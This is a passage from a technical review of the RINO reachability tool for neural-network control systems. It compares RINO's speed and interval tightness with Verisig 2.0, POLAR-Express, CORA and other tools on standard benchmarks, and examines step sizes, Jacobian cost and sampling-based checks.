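| TORA, tanh | 2.54 s | 39 | out of memory | 0.98–1.28 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 2.39 s | 43 | out of memory | 0.68–1.33 | – |

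The time ratios range from 8.9 to 500.8. The paper's text gives 13 to 638.5, which does not match its table. The B1 tanh widths for ReachNN* are corrected here because the published ratios, 0.97 and 2.45, come from dividing the ReachNN* widths for the sigmoid controller by RINO's widths for the tanh controller.

Excluding TORA, the interval widths from RINO and Verisig 2.0 differ by less than 10% for 20 of the 28 state variables that can be compared. The large differences are all in ACC, B1 and B2, with RINO tighter on some variables and Verisig 2.0 tighter on others. In B2, RINO's interval is much narrower for the first variable and much wider for the second.

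The TORA widths for RINO and Verisig 2.0 probably describe two different systems. With the tanh controller, RINO's interval for the weight's angular velocity after 5 seconds is [0.307, 0.332], and Verisig 2.0's is [0.492, 0.524]. Two valid enclosures of the same reachable set must overlap, and these don't. The likely cause is a difference in control step. RINO's runs used 0.1 seconds, but Sasaki and colleagues give 0.5 seconds for these controllers, with the same starting set and horizon. If Verisig 2.0 also used 0.5 seconds, it analyzed the network 10 times and RINO 50, so the time ratios for TORA aren't meaningful either.

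Much of RINO's speed comes from its longer time steps. For ACC, RINO takes 100 steps and Verisig 2.0 takes at least 5,000. When Goubault and Putot shortened RINO's step to 0.01 seconds, it was still 7 to 235 times faster than Verisig 2.0. When they ran Verisig 2.0 with RINO's step of 0.05 seconds, it finished only the two TORA tests and became too imprecise on the other ten.

### Later tests

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, compared their tool with RINO and five others. They tuned each tool's settings for each benchmark, aiming for similar precision, and then compared running times. RINO can only handle smooth activation functions, so it could be run on only 17 tests. POLAR-Express settled all 17, while RINO settled 12, could not decide one, and crashed on four with a division by zero. (The text mentions three crashes, but the results table has four.)

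On B1 to B5 and TORA, which have two to four state variables, RINO was about as fast as POLAR-Express, usually finishing within a few seconds. It fell behind on larger systems:

| Benchmark | State variables | RINO | POLAR-Express | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 6 | 10.1 s | 2.8 s | 3.7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 121.3 s | 8.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | crashed | 529 s | invalid result |

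RINO also computes the Jacobian, which the other two tools don't need, and this may explain part of the gap. In attitude control, all six starting values are uncertain, so the Jacobian has 36 entries.

The crashes could come from the way RINO computes tanh, as 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1. For x in [−1, 1], e^(−2x) is at least 0.135, but its best linear approximation has an error of 1.51, and the resulting affine form ranges down to −2.89. The denominator's enclosure then contains 0, and the division fails. Intersecting the affine form with an ordinary interval would prevent this. This explanation is a guess, since Wang and colleagues describe the crashes only as bugs.

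Verification tools have become faster since 2022. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over the previous year. RINO does not take part in the latest competition, whose results appeared in July 2026, although Sasaki and colleagues cite it. Four tools ran on the same server, and some of their times were:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
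|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.04 s | 0.12 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 s | – | 14 min |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 s | 58 min | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |

CROWN-Reach combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models for the plant. As with the cruise controller, immrax analyzed TORA with a network that acts continuously.

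RINO took 2.5 seconds for TORA with the tanh controller in 2022, on a laptop and apparently with five times as many control steps. That time is still within the range of the 2026 results, but RINO's large lead over Verisig 2.0 back then is weak evidence of how it would compare today. Running times also depend on what a tool measures. Wang and colleagues found that JuliaReach by default reports the time of a second, identical run. They timed the first run instead and got about 20 seconds for TORA.

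Whether a proof succeeds often depends on the size of the starting set. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor's requirement by cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Three tools proved spacecraft docking safe in the 2023 test, but each starting position varied by only 2 and the starting velocity was fixed. In the competition benchmark, which is still unsolved, the positions vary by 36 and the velocities vary too.

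Frequent control steps are another difficulty. In the cart-pole benchmark, a network balances a pole by moving a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA proved the requirement only after each starting range was reduced to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the repeated interaction between network and plant makes the bounds too loose. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

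### Shorter steps can make the bounds worse

For most of the 2022 benchmarks, it made little difference whether RINO's time step was 0.05 or 0.01 seconds. B1 is the exception:

| Variable | Outer width, step 0.05 | Outer width, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| B1, tanh, x₁ | 0.122 | 0.238 |
| B1, tanh, x₂ | 0.051 | 0.220 |
| B1, sigmoid, x₁ | 0.052 | 0.094 |
| B1, sigmoid, x₂ | 0.029 | 0.070 |
| B3, tanh, x₁ | 0.0274 | 0.0256 |
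| B4, tanh, x₁ | 0.0118 | 0.0118 |
| TORA, tanh, x₁ | 0.0258 | 0.0267 |

Goubault and Putot explain that shorter steps don't always help, generally because they reduce the Taylor remainder but add approximation errors more often. On B1, the shorter step raises the number of steps over 7 seconds from 140 to 700.

The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because B3 goes from 120 steps to 600 and the bounds on its first variable get slightly tighter. The plants probably matter too. B1 obeys x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u·x₂² − x₁, which is Moore's rotating system plus a control term. The rotation does not shrink earlier errors, and 7 seconds is a little more than a full turn. In B3, x₁' is −x₁ times a positive factor, so errors in x₁ tend to decay.

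The shorter step also removed B1's only inner approximation at the final time. With the sigmoid controller, the inner interval for x₁ was 0.013 wide at a step of 0.05 and empty at 0.01.

Running time grew by a smaller factor than the number of steps, because the network acts no more often than before. B1 with the tanh controller, where the network still acts 35 times, took 4.0 seconds instead of 0.9. Since every run gives a valid enclosure, a user can try several step sizes and intersect the results.

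### Where the inner sets survive

In the earlier example of B1 with the sigmoid controller, only the inner approximation could prove that x₁ can exceed 1. The violation probably comes early, since without the control term x₁ would peak at 1.08 after about 0.6 seconds on the run from (0.9, 0.6). To refute a requirement, RINO therefore needs a good inner set only at the moment of the violation, not at the end of the run.

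The table shows some of the non-empty inner intervals at the final time. The time step was 1 second for Mountain Car and 0.05 seconds for the other systems.

| Variable | Outer width | Inner width | Inner / outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, follower's position | 1.141 | 0.843 | 0.74 |
| TORA, tanh, cart's velocity | 0.0275 | 0.0192 | 0.70 |
| B4, tanh, x₂ | 0.0119 | 0.0068 | 0.58 |
| Discrete Mountain Car, position | 0.188 | 0.095 | 0.51 |
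| B3, tanh, x₁ | 0.0274 | 0.0085 | 0.31 |
| B1, sigmoid, x₁ | 0.0518 | 0.0131 | 0.25 |

The continuous-time tests have 38 state variables, counting each controller separately, and 13 of them have a non-empty inner interval. Three of the 13 belong to ACC's lead car, which the network does not influence, and their inner and outer intervals agree to every published digit.

In every continuous-time test, the inner interval is empty for the variable whose rate of change contains the network's command, such as the follower's acceleration in ACC or the angular velocity in TORA. A likely cause is that the network's uncertain derivatives directly enter this variable's row of the Jacobian. A controller that corrects deviations also makes the true derivatives small, so loose bounds on them easily include 0.

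Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, needs a different explanation. The continuous-time version has no inner intervals at the end of its 75 seconds, while the discrete-time version has them for both variables, each about half as wide as the outer interval. But the outer position interval is narrower in continuous time, 0.135 compared with 0.188, so a narrower outer interval does not guarantee an inner one.

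One likely cause is the time step of 1 second, which is 20 times as long as in the other tests. In continuous time, the program has to bound a Taylor remainder over that whole second for both the state and the Jacobian. The discrete-time version has no remainder, because one step is a single evaluation of f.

The two versions also behave differently. The discrete one moves the car at its old velocity for a full step and ends in a different range of positions. We know from its inner interval that the positions spread to nearly five times their starting width, so the derivatives are probably large enough for their bounds to exclude 0. Running the continuous version with shorter steps would help separate the two causes, but Goubault and Putot published it only with the 1-second step.

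### What the Jacobian costs

For a system with n state variables and p parameters, Goubault and Putot estimate that computing the Jacobian multiplies the work by about n + p. The increase was far larger in one measurement, for the quadrotor with 14 state variables. On a standard laptop, the outer approximation over a 5-second horizon took 6.3 seconds, while the inner and outer approximations together took 996 seconds, or 158 times as long.

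The formula would give a factor of at most 17 for this quadrotor, counting its three uncertain starting values as parameters. The number of differential equations grows only fourfold, from 14 to 56. The difference may be partly because the Jacobian's formulas contain many more products. Each product adds an unknown, and operations on affine forms take longer with more unknowns. Enclosing the Jacobian may also have required shorter time steps.

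The computation is not always this slow. On the Laub–Loomis model, a standard benchmark with seven state variables, RINO took 24 seconds to compute both the inner and outer approximations. Tools that compute only the outer one take between 1 and 20 seconds, according to Goubault and Putot.

RINO was also much faster than two earlier methods for inner approximations, though sometimes less precise. On the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, RINO took 1.26 seconds, while the published time for a 2014 method was 89 seconds. But RINO's inner set was 27.7% as wide as its outer set in the worst direction, compared with 55% for the older method. On another small example, RINO took 0.02 seconds and a method based on convex optimisation took more than 334 seconds, though the target sets differed slightly because RINO cannot represent a ball exactly.

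Inputs that vary over time raise the cost further, since each one adds a column to the Jacobian at every time step. The tests below all cover 1 second in 100 steps:

| System | State variables | Inputs | Constant inputs | Time-varying inputs | Time-varying, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins vehicle | 3 | 4 | 11.58 s | – | 428.1 s |
| Simplified quadrotor | 6 | 2 | 0.87 s | 15.56 s | 30.52 s |
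| Hovering quadrotor | 10 | 6 | 1.26 s | 9.98 s | – |

Much of the increase in computation time comes from the Jacobian's extra columns. If all four of the Dubins vehicle's inputs can change at every step, its Jacobian grows from 7 columns to 403 over the run. The average is 205, 29 times as many as with constant inputs, and the measured time rose by a factor of 37. The same calculation gives a factor of 13 for the simplified quadrotor, where the measured factor was 18. For the hovering quadrotor it gives 20, but the measured factor was only 8, perhaps because some of its inputs stayed constant.

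The Dubins test changed two things at once, so its factor of 37 is not due to time variation alone. Goubault and Putot write that treating inputs as disturbances hardly affects the running time. This holds for the hovering quadrotor with constant inputs, but treating inputs as disturbances doubled the running time for the simplified quadrotor with time-varying inputs.

Splitting the starting set multiplies these times. In the Dubins tests, the program split the range of headings into 100 pieces. Without splitting, the version with constant inputs took 0.14 seconds.

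### Judging tightness by sampling

The exact reachable set is usually unknown, so RINO simulates runs from a grid of starting states and inputs and compares the spread of their final states with the computed intervals. The documentation by Goubault and Putot defines three ratios of widths, which are all meant to be close to 1:

- sampled / outer,
- inner / sampled,
- inner / outer.

Only the third measure gives a guarantee, because it doesn't depend on samples. The true range lies between the inner and outer intervals. For x₁ in B1 with the sigmoid controller, the inner interval is 0.25 times as wide as the outer one, so the outer interval is at most four times as wide as the true range. This ratio alone doesn't determine which interval is loose, but the sampled range is almost indistinguishable from the outer approximation, which suggests that the inner interval is the loose one.

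Samples can miss the extremes of the true range, which makes the outer interval look looser than it is and the inner one look better. For example, with the tanh controller and a control step of 1.25, the runs from the two ends of the starting range finish at −0.0749 and −0.0713, a spread of 0.0036. The true range is 0.0065 wide, because the lowest final state comes from a start between those ends. The mean-value outer interval is 3.4 times as wide as the true range, but six times as wide as the spread of the two runs.

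A finer grid fixes this for one variable, but with many variables the grid soon becomes too large. RINO therefore lets the user limit how many variables it samples, and it holds the rest at their centre values. The samples then leave out the spread caused by the fixed variables, so an inner interval can be wider than the sampled range.

Agreement with sampled runs does not prove that an enclosure is valid, because the runs between the samples remain unchecked. Xie and Alanwar used sampling only to look for errors. They checked every computed set against many simulated runs and found none outside. A single run that falls outside by more than rounding error shows that something is wrong. This happened in the 2023 comparison, where Wang and colleagues found simulated runs of the 12-variable quadrotor outside the sets CORA had computed.
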